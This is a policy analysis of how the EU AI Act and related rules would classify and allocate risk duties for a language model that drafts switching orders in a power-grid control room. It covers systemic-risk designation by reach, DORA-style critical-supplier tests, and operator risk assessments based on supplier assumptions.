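| Digital | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets; predicting network load |

Some of the electricity examples are hard to reconcile. Anomaly detection is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if a human operator checks its results, because then it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A single product could easily meet both conditions.

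### Whether the control-room model qualifies

A supplier could argue that the control-room model isn't a safety component because its purpose is to save engineers time, a dispatcher approves every draft, and the interlocks work without it. The outage-warning tool in the table is not high-risk partly because it does not act by itself, and the control-room model doesn't either.

But another reason the Commission gives for excluding the outage-warning tool is that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. A wrong switching order can cause one, and can put a crew on a live line. The translation tool is a closer comparison. It too only passes words between a control room and people in the field, but the Commission considers it high-risk because safe operation depends on those words.

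The July amendment strengthens the case for calling the model high-risk. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation, efficiency and similar functions, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". Both paragraphs apply throughout the Act, including to Annex III, and neither exempts a system because a person approves its output. Under the earlier assumptions, the control room has a harmful event about once every four years, so the danger is more than theoretical.

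A supplier would therefore be unwise to assume that the model is outside the category. An authority following the infrastructure chapter of the draft guidelines could decide that the model is outside it, because drafting an order does not directly protect the grid. The draft guidelines predate the final text of the amendment and quote the old definition, so the final guidelines may resolve the question.

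The exception in Article 6(3) probably would not help the supplier. It covers systems with an Annex III use that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. It never covers systems that profile people. McCann FitzGerald expect it to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a grid does more than a narrow supporting task. A complete switching order contains nearly the whole decision, so drafting one is probably more than preparation.

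A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasons before supplying the system and register the system in an EU database. A provider that concludes its tool is not a safety component does not have to do either, so authorities are less likely to notice that conclusion, even though it has the same effect as using the exception.

### General-purpose products and excluded uses

A provider normally determines a system's purpose through its instructions, contracts and advertising. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose. The European Commission proposes that if the provider presents the assistant as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose and make it high-risk, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

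Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. The provider has to describe any limit clearly and concretely in all its materials. A contract that bans hazardous uses may therefore not protect a company whose website advertises the assistant to power companies. The default applies to AI systems, such as a chat assistant, but probably not to a bare model that other companies build into their own products.

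Suppose the distributor subscribes to a chat assistant for customer letters, and its dispatchers start using it to draft switching orders. Assuming that this is a high-risk use, who has the provider's duties depends on whether the supplier had clearly excluded it. If the supplier had, the distributor has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. If the supplier had not, the assistant was high-risk from the start, so the supplier has the provider's duties and the distributor is only a deployer.

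If a supplier clearly excludes high-risk use, the distributor also loses the supplier's help. Article 25, as amended by the European Union, requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. The new provider may then have no right to the information under Article 25, even though it has the most to find out.

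### Duties from the developer to the operator

If the control-room model is high-risk, each company in the chain has its own duties.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Article 53: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Integrator | Provider of a high-risk system | Articles 9, 16 and 43: risk management, testing, instructions, quality management and a conformity assessment |
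| Power distributor | Deployer | Article 26: follow the instructions, assign competent reviewers, monitor the system and keep logs |

Article 53 requires developers to give integrators information that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limits, including its intended tasks, input and output formats, and training data. Developers do not have to include an error rate for switching orders. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk also have extra duties.

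The integrator has the most to do. Article 9 requires it to identify and reduce the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep doing so throughout the system's life. It must consider correct use and foreseeable misuse, and the misuse it considers should include a dispatcher who approves drafts without reading them. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and make those people aware of automation bias.

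A conformity assessment is the provider's formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For infrastructure, the integrator does this check itself. Among Annex III systems, an outside body currently has a role only for biometric ones. The integrator's signature is therefore evidence that it followed a procedure, but not that an independent engineer agreed with the result.

Article 25(4) also requires the integrator and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away. A developer would probably struggle to make such an agreement with every company that downloads its model. The July amendment introduced fines for breaching this duty or the duty to help a new provider.

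National authorities will supervise high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure, even where one company develops both the model and the system. In most other fields, the EU's AI Office would supervise a system built by the model's developer. The Commission remains responsible for the model, so an investigation of a bad switching order could involve two regulators.

### The control-room example as a finished product

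If the distributor buys a finished drafting tool, the integrator is the provider and must state in its instructions the accuracy it found in testing.

As deployer, the distributor must choose reviewers with the competence, training and authority to reject a draft. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant, so it would be responsible for an out-of-date network diagram. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk, it must tell the integrator and the authority and stop using the tool. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months. In the example, six months of logs would cover 5,000 drafts with only about 25 errors, so it would be wise to keep them longer.

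Only the distributor knows its network well enough to estimate how large an outage a wrong order could cause, but Article 26 does not require it to make that estimate. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but exempts infrastructure systems.

After a serious incident, the distributor must inform the integrator immediately, and the integrator must report it to the authorities. A death counts as a serious incident, but a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible". A company could therefore argue that a ten-hour blackout does not qualify once the power is back.

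The distributor could also become a provider after buying the tool. The European Commission lists three ways in which this can happen:

- The company puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk.
- It substantially modifies such a system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Connecting the drafting tool directly to the breakers would probably be a substantial modification, because the integrator assessed the tool with a dispatcher approving its drafts.

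### The control-room example as the distributor's own tool

If the distributor's engineers connect a general-purpose model to the network data, write the prompts and put the tool into service without an integrator, the distributor is both provider and deployer. It needs a risk management system, technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment before the tool produces its first draft for real use.

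The advantage of this arrangement is that the distributor, which has to manage the risk, also knows the network, the reviewers and the interlocks, so it can trace an error from the draft to the customer. As a company building on the model, it is also entitled to the developer's documentation under Article 53. The disadvantage is that engineers who spent a year building the tool would be checking whether it is safe, so the distributor should have people outside the project challenge the result, as a bank would.

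The distributor would also bear the whole cost of compliance, which an integrator could spread across its customers. If the paperwork took 2,000 hours, an integrator with 20 customers would spend 100 hours per customer, while the distributor would spend all 2,000 on one control room. Small and medium-sized companies can use simplified documentation and quality management, but many power distributors are too large to qualify.

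### Dates and duties until then

The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duties on staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
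| 2 August 2026 | Power to fine those developers; rules on disclosing chatbots and marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

The Annex I date no longer applies to machinery in the same way, because the amendment moved AI in machines to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law by the same date, so a factory that buys an AI-controlled press will have to look there for the rules on it.

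Until December 2027, the Act imposes few requirements that bear on a switching order. The distributor must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though since the amendment it no longer has to ensure that they reach a sufficient level. The developer must already document its model. A chatbot that answers the distributor's customers must disclose that it is AI, so the Act currently sets a more specific requirement for customer service than for the control room. Existing electricity and workplace safety law still applies to both.

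Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a provider lawfully supplies a single unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch its drafting tool in November 2027, before the duties apply. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

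It is unclear how this rule will apply to a tool whose underlying model changes every six months. A new model could double the tool's error rate even if the integrator's own software stays the same. Not counting such a replacement as a significant change in design would defeat much of the law's purpose.

### Criticism from both directions

The EU has already amended the law in response to the complaint that the high-risk category is too burdensome. In the amendment's recitals, it accepts that late standards and slow national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the old definition of a safety component risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified.

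The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards supporting the Act. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Without the standards, a company can still comply with the Act, but it cannot benefit from the legal presumption of compliance that following them provides. The delay is a good argument for more time, but it has little bearing on which systems should be high-risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements have not changed.

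Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* predicted that the first commentators would say the draft narrowed the high-risk category, including for critical infrastructure. Modulos sells compliance software, so it would benefit from a wider category. The European Commission defends the category as "limited and proportionate", covering only systems that pose a significant risk to health and safety or could harm fundamental rights. For products, it says it also wants to avoid unnecessary burdens on low-risk uses of AI.

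That is a sensible aim, but some of the exclusions for electricity are too generous. The European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances can affect grid stability and so the electricity supply, yet it excludes the forecasting system because the link to harm is not direct. For outage-warning systems, it considers the effects of false warnings but not of failures to warn, such as that of FirstEnergy's alarm software before the 2003 blackout.

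## Using a model's reach to decide whether it is a systemic risk

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on how a company uses an AI system. Separate rules apply to the general-purpose model underlying the system, and the strictest apply only to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine, which may be dangerous before anyone knows which aircraft will use it.

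The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or safety. It must also be able to spread through the companies that build on the model. Reach roughly means how widely people use a model, so an assessor might hope to use it to identify the models on which power grids and hospitals depend.

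### Training compute and designation

A model can enter the category in two ways, which the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. The first is to have high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

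Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on twice the data would put it well over. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* reports that the AI Office generally treats a language-generating model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

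The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. Like developers' own capability thresholds, the compute figure does not change with the model's use.

In the second route, the Commission designates a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission must find, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the first route. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

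| Annex XIII criterion | Effect of using the model in a control room |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | None |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | None |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, time or energy use | None |
| (d) Kinds of input and output | None, unless the model was built for unusual data |
| (e) Capabilities, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Some, if the model acts by itself |
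| (f) Reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | Adds one user |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Adds a few dispatchers |

The presumption in (f) settles only that criterion. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says that designation should rest on an overall assessment, so reaching 10,000 registered customers does not by itself make a model a systemic risk. The Act also counts companies to which the developer has made the model available, so a firm that registered and then hardly used it may count as much as one that uses it in a control room.

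It is unclear whether reach alone could be enough to classify a model as a systemic risk. Under Recital 111, a model can qualify through either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact due to its reach, but the legal definition ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. That definition is in an article, which a recital can help interpret but cannot override. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) consider it legally feasible to treat reach as one factor. If the Commission designated a model mainly because of its number of customers, the developer would probably contest the designation.

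### Two models with very different users

Suppose two developers each train a model with 10²⁴ operations, so the compute presumption applies to neither. The first has 12,000 small marketing firms in the EU as customers. The second has 40 customers: 20 power distributors and 20 hospitals. The first developer exceeds the business-user threshold by 20%, while the second reaches only 0.4% of it.

Each marketing firm drafts 1,000 texts a year, 1 in 200 is wrong, and each wrong text wastes $50 of somebody's time. Across all the firms, that makes 60,000 wrong texts a year, which cost $3 million. The distributors use their model as in the control-room example, with the same reviewers and interlocks, and each has an expected loss of about 13,000 customer-hours a year. If a customer-hour without power costs $20, the 20 distributors together have an expected loss of about $5.2 million a year.

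| | Marketing model | Operators' model |
|---|---|---|
| Registered business users | 12,000 | 40 |
| High market impact presumed | Yes | No |
| Expected loss a year | $3 million | $5.2 million from the distributors alone |
| Expected loss per customer | $250 | $260,000 per distributor |
| Loss on a very bad day | $2.4 million, if every text is wrong | $200 million, if two regions black out |

The annual totals depend on the price of a customer-hour, and below about $12 the marketing model would have the larger expected loss. The operators' model would still have a far larger loss on the very bad day. These figures also leave out deaths and anything that could go wrong in the 20 hospitals.

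The count of 40 may even be too high. If all the operators bought a finished product from one integrator, the developer might have only one registered business user. Röttger and colleagues similarly warn that one customer using a model through a programming interface may serve many people the developer never sees.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes a dispatcher who asks the model for a draft, but not the half a million customers who lose power because of that draft. They exclude indirect exposure because almost every internet user is indirectly exposed to the major models, so counting it would be meaningless. This makes sense for the danger they study, a biased chatbot gradually shifting the opinions of millions of people. They mention use in infrastructure, healthcare and finance as another way to define reach, but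 leave it outside their scope.

They also argue that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. That seems right if reach means only the number of users. Twenty control rooms using a model are dangerous because of the equipment they operate, while twenty marketing firms using the same model would not be.

### Whether another criterion would catch the operators' model

Criterion (e) is the most promising. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. A model that opened breakers itself would have a good deal of both, and much more than one that drafts orders for a dispatcher, even if the dispatcher barely checks them. The tools also usually belong to the integrator's software, so the developer could say they are not part of its model.

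A lawyer could also rely on the phrase "an impact equivalent", together with the definition's reference to public health and safety. But again, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a weaker model would probably leave out earthing steps more often. The operators' model would therefore be hard to designate under the present text. However, the Commission can amend Annex XIII by delegated act, so it could try to add a criterion for critical uses without waiting for a new law.

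Many real operators would not fall into this gap because they would use frontier models, which were almost certainly trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. EPRI's grid-study assistant, for example, can use frontier models. For those models, the important question is whether the extra duties address errors in infrastructure.

### What classification adds

The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover, or have a model withdrawn.

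Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set of these requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not publicly named the companies that received it.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which explains how to meet the duties. Under the code, developers must always assess four specified risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a wider list of risks that could stem from the model, analyse them, and decide which are systemic.

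Ordinary errors in infrastructure could fall within the wider list of risks to consider. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that these include major accidents and threats to critical sectors. The Code also tells developers to take into account incident records, adoption trends and, where reasonably foreseeable, other software that companies may build the model into. A developer that knew 20 control rooms were using its model to draft orders would find it hard to justify not considering the risk of a fault that affects them all.

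But the developer decides whether such a risk is systemic, and the Code refers it to the Act's definition if it is unsure. It could conclude that a missing earthing step is not specific to high-impact capabilities and assess it no further. It must, however, treat the four specified risks as systemic. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission's summary of the relevant large-scale harms named those four and threats to fundamental rights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, likewise addresses "potential catastrophic risks". In practice the Code probably leads developers to study the specified risks closely and ordinary errors in infrastructure very little.

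The Code also gives operators no part in the assessment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign, all within its own company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

### Designations so far

By late November 2026, the Commission did not appear to have designated any model based on its reach, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

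The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine because of its user numbers, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that in 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot with this status. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI must now assess risks such as illegal content and effects on minors and elections, and pay for an outside audit every year. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

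This case shows why regulators like user counts. OpenAI had published the number itself, and it was more than three times the threshold, so there was little to dispute. But a distributor that connected an OpenAI model to its network data would probably not increase a count of people who search with ChatGPT.

### Critical suppliers in finance

Financial regulators start instead from how much firms depend on a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, allows the European financial supervisors to designate technology suppliers as critical. They consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical or important functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

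The supervisors named 19 companies in their first list, in November 2025. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft were on it, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. Google Cloud is part of a group that develops its own AI models, but it was probably listed for its cloud services.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any supplier, including any AI developer, and Parliament's Treasury Committee was pressing it to act.

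Tests like DORA's would reverse the ranking of the two invented models. A marketing firm could switch to another model in an afternoon, and nothing critical would stop during the switch. The distributors and hospitals are important customers that use their model in critical work. But DORA covers only suppliers to financial firms, so it would not apply to their model. It also deals mainly with outages, cyber attacks and similar disruption, not wrong outputs.

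### Counting critical uses

The AI Act could borrow from these rules in at least two ways. One is to measure how hard a model is to replace. This would help assess the risk from outages, but it could miss ordinary errors altogether. A distributor that can go back to writing orders by hand within an hour is not very dependent on its model, yet it would still receive 50 wrong drafts a year.

Another way to measure a model's reach is to count the critical operators that use it. But 500 utilities that use a model only for customer letters would score higher than 20 that use it for switching orders. The count would also have to include what each operator uses the model for, such as drafting commands for equipment or suggesting doses, and developers do not have that information. Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering a model report how many people use it each month, and they assume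 that nothing can be known about the content of those users' requests.

Operators know what they use a model for. DORA already requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, mark those that support critical or important functions, and report it to their supervisors. A similar register could work for power and health. If 2,000 operators each spent 20 hours a year on it, at $75 an hour, it would cost $3 million a year. A wide blackout costs $100 million on the assumptions above, so the register would pay for itself if it helped prevent one every 33 years.

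The register would have errors too. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys of the public partly because people often do not know which model they are using, and an operator that buys a finished product may not know either. The operator could require the integrator to disclose the model, but that information might be outdated after the next update. A list of which model each control room uses would also be valuable to an attacker, so the authority would have to keep it secret.

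There is a reasonable case for leaving the designation test unchanged. Röttger and colleagues point out that a wider test would burden more developers and could draw attention away from the most dangerous capabilities. The burden would also be heavy for a specialised supplier. If the extra duties cost $2 million a year, the marketing model's developer could recover this by charging each customer $167, while the developer of the operators' model would have to charge each customer $50,000. That developer might stop selling to hospitals, which might then turn to a less suitable model.

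Supporters of the present arrangement can add that the high-risk rules already deal with dangerous uses, which is a good argument when only one control room is concerned. But the integrator assesses its own system and has no duty to find out how many other control rooms rely on the same model. An authority could use the register to find this out without designating anyone, much as a lead agency could if the US designated AI as a critical sector. If one distributor reported a missing earthing step, the authority would know which 19 others to call.

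## Who should assess the risk of a particular deployment

A register of critical uses would show an authority which operators rely on a model, but someone would still have to assess each deployment. For the control-room model, that means estimating how often its drafts are wrong, identifying which barriers stop the wrong drafts, and working out what happens when a wrong draft gets past all of them. The developer, the integrator, the operator and the regulator each have part of the information needed to do this.

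### The US framework of 2024

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to divide the work in its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. According to Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the department published it on 14 November 2024 together with an advisory group, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Companies can choose whether to follow it.

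Morrison Foerster lists the framework's five areas of responsibility as securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and impact. The framework also covers three kinds of vulnerability: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. A wrong switching order that no attacker caused would be a failure of design or implementation.

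DHS addresses its recommendations to five groups. The table combines Morrison Foerster's account with Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*.

| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers of hardware and software; control access; protect data centres |
| AI developers | Test for dangerous capabilities, biases, failure modes and vulnerabilities; support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks |
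| Infrastructure owners and operators | Include AI in cybersecurity; protect customer data; disclose how they use AI; monitor its performance and share the results |
| Civil society | Help to write standards; research tests of AI for infrastructure |
| Public sector | Support responsible use; advance standards of practice |

In both summaries of the framework, developers test the model, and operators secure it and monitor it in use. Neither summary names anyone to assess, before deployment, how the model's failures could affect a particular network, given its layout. Biometric Update lists regular risk assessments, covering technical and operational factors, among the framework's general recommendations but does not say who should do them. The framework itself may be more specific.

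The advice has no separate category for the integrator. The integrator could reasonably regard itself as a developer, but the advice for developers is written largely for companies that train models.

The board behind the framework lasted less than a year. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that in January 2025 the new administration removed the members of every DHS advisory committee, though they could reapply. In March, DHS announced that it would terminate the board itself, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

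Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary who convened the board, had told reporters that the framework "will endure" and that all 23 members supported it. He was partly right, since a September 2026 commentary, SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, still recommends the framework. But Mayorkas had relied on the board's members to persuade other companies to adopt it, and the board no longer exists.

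The profile that NIST proposed in April 2026 would first help the operator choose risk management practices, before the operator states its requirements to developers. The concept note lists deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, as one of the stringent requirements that infrastructure can have. A language model in its usual configuration would not meet that requirement. As of 30 September, NIST's AI programme page did not mention a draft of the profile.

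### Operators

Apart from the model's error rate, the risk in the control room depends mostly on the distributor. If an assessment shows that too many wrong orders get through, the distributor can give reviewers more time, fit better interlocks or keep the model away from the hospital's feeder.

The distributor also holds the licence to run the network and is responsible for its crews. If the developer assessed the risk, the distributor would still have to answer to its regulator for a blackout, so it would need to check the developer's work.

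The main objection is that the distributor would not bear most of the cost of a wrong assessment. At $20 per customer-hour, the wide blackout in the example costs customers $100 million. If each customer would have used one kilowatt-hour per hour, and the distributor earns 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it loses $250,000 in revenue. Fines, repairs and lawsuits would add to that, but a manager comparing the savings from the model with the company's own losses could easily accept a risk that its customers would not.

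Many operators also lack the staff to assess a deployment's risk. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), compares the spread of AI to the 1990s shift in which utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. This is only an analogy, but it is a fair warning about what can happen when hundreds of companies each adopt a technology that few of them can evaluate.

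### Developers

A developer knows how its model failed in training and testing, and it knows before anyone else when the model will change. It is also the only company that can notice the same mistake across all its customers. Suppose an update makes the model omit the earthing step whenever a request covers two lines, and such a request comes up once a month in each of 20 control rooms. Each distributor normally finds about four wrong drafts a month, so it probably wouldn't find one more unusual. The developer could see 20 identical omissions and correct the model for everyone.

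In practice, it would see them only if the distributors reported their corrections, because it usually cannot tell what a dispatcher did with a draft.

Developers could not assess every site either. If a developer had 10,000 business customers and spent 100 hours on each, it would need a million hours, or about 600 engineers working full-time for a year. Those engineers would have to rely on each customer's description of its interlocks. They would also have a conflict of interest, because their employer would earn money from each deployment they approved.

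The better argument is that developers should have to share what they know. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models rests on the idea that developers have a "particular responsibility" to make sure that regulators and the companies building on their models understand those models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the DHS framework's provisions on evaluating capabilities, testing security and building secure internal systems. A distributor would find the results of such evaluations and tests useful, but could not learn from them how many homes a wrong order could cut off.

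### Integrators

The integrator understands the model's role better than the developer and has seen more control rooms than any one distributor. It chose the model, wrote the prompts and built the checks that drafts pass through. It may also be able to hold back a new version until testing is complete. The EU AI Act gives the integrator the largest share of the duties for a high-risk system.

However, an integrator's assessment describes a typical customer. It might find that interlocks at 20 distributors block an average of 95% of the wrong orders that reach them. With that average, interlocks could block 97.4% at 19 of the distributors and only 50% at the other. That distributor would have 2.5 harmful events a year instead of 0.25, and it could not tell this from the assessment.

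### Regulators

A regulator has no product to sell and can compel companies to hand over information. It can also represent the customers, who would suffer most of the harm from a blackout. The acceptable frequency of blackouts is a public question, so a distributor and its supplier should not decide it between themselves.

Pendleton and colleagues argue that time to act is limited, because changing course will become harder and more expensive as infrastructure comes to depend on AI. They find few guardrails so far. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and better visibility into deployed systems. NIST is considering guidance on malfunctions as well as attacks, which would help with ordinary errors.

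The arguments against having regulators assess deployments are mostly practical. If approval took a year and the supplier replaced the model every six months, each model would be out of use before the regulator approved it. Dispatchers and managers might also treat official approval as proof that the drafts were right. A regulator could avoid both problems by leaving assessments to operators and instead setting the limit on risk, inspecting a sample of the assessments and collecting error reports.

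It seems best for the operator to assess the deployment and sign the assessment, because nobody else can trace how a wrong instruction from the model could get past the operator's safeguards and affect its customers. Small operators could share a team of assessors. Operators will still need evidence from their suppliers, and carmakers have a method for obtaining such evidence.

### Safety elements out of context

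A chip maker often designs a chip before it knows which car will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chip maker cannot analyse the whole car, so it writes down its assumptions about the car. For example, it might assume that a separate device will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if it freezes. It then designs and tests the chip to be safe under those assumptions, and supplies the assumptions with the chip.

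Each company proves only what it can observe. The company that designs the braking system has to check each assumption against the real car. If the restart takes 50 milliseconds, the company can change the braking system, have the chip changed, or show that the difference does no harm.

The method needs some adjustment for a language model. A chip maker can promise that its chip will meet a requirement as long as the assumptions hold, but the supplier of a drafting tool can only report how often the tool was wrong in tests. Unlike a chip, the model can also change after delivery, and the supplier's statement has to lapse when it does.

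### A statement for the control room

In the control-room example, the integrator would write the statement using information from the developer. It could begin:

*This tool drafts switching orders for planned work. In a test on 1,000 past requests, 5 drafts were wrong. The result applies only to the model version tested. We consider the tool suitable for use where the assumptions below hold.*

The distributor would then have to prove each assumption.

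| The integrator assumes that | The distributor proves it by |
|---|---|
| The tool drafts up to 10,000 orders a year, all for planned work | Counting drafts and blocking emergency requests |
| The network diagram is never more than a day out of date | Comparing 50 randomly chosen switches with the diagram each month |
| Reviewers catch at least 80% of wrong drafts | Planting 100 drafts with known errors |
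| Interlocks read the actual positions of switches and block at least 95% of the wrong orders that get past review | Tracing where each interlock gets its data, and testing it with wrong orders |
| Crews test every line before they touch it | Making unannounced visits |
| The model does not change without 30 days' notice | Putting this in the contract, and rerunning a fixed set of requests every week |
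| Engineers can take over all drafting within an hour | Switching the tool off for one day every three months |

Some of this evidence requires many tests. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 80% of wrong drafts, the distributor would need them to catch 87 of the 100 planted ones. To show with the same confidence that interlocks block at least 95% of wrong orders, it would need 59 tests in a row without a failure. Those tests should use the orders that reviewers missed, because they may be harder for the interlocks too. If reviewers miss 13 in every 100, the distributor would have to plant about 450 errors to collect 59 such orders. Distributors with similar interlocks could pool their results.

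The statement might prompt the distributor to check interlocks it would otherwise never have looked at. Suppose it finds that the interlocks at 12 of its 80 substations rely on the network diagram instead of reading the switches. The assumption is false there, so the distributor could replace those interlocks or have engineers write the orders for those substations by hand.

Even if the statement is entirely correct, the risk could still be too high. Five errors in 1,000 test drafts could still mean as many as 116 wrong drafts a year. If reviewers caught 80% of these and interlocks blocked 95% of the rest, there would be about 1.2 harmful events a year. If 1% of those events spread, there would be a wide blackout about once every 86 years, but the distributor's limit was once every 1,000 years. Only the distributor can calculate the blackout rate, because the integrator does not know how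 faults spread on the distributor's network.

A supplier could also abuse the method by assuming that reviewers catch every error. No control room could meet that assumption, so the supplier could blame the distributor for any accident. A distributor should therefore reject any assumption it can't test, and ask the supplier to name a site where all the assumptions hold.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

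The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) places the duty on the operator. If a "critical" AI system controls critical infrastructure in whole or in part, the organisation using it must develop a reasonable risk management policy. The organisation must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's, when it writes the policy. A plan it has prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

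The duty is weak. The operator has to write the policy "after deploying the system", so the system could give a wrong order before anyone has assessed the risk. The Act does not require the operator to show the policy to a regulator, and it sets no penalty for failing to write one.

The control-room model may not count as critical. The Act excludes systems that perform a preparatory task for an assessment, and drafting an order for a dispatcher could qualify. A broader exclusion covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, make recommendations or generate content, provided it is subject to an acceptable use policy that bans unlawful content. The major developers have such policies, so a developer's policy against misuse could relieve the distributor of its duty to manage ordinary errors.

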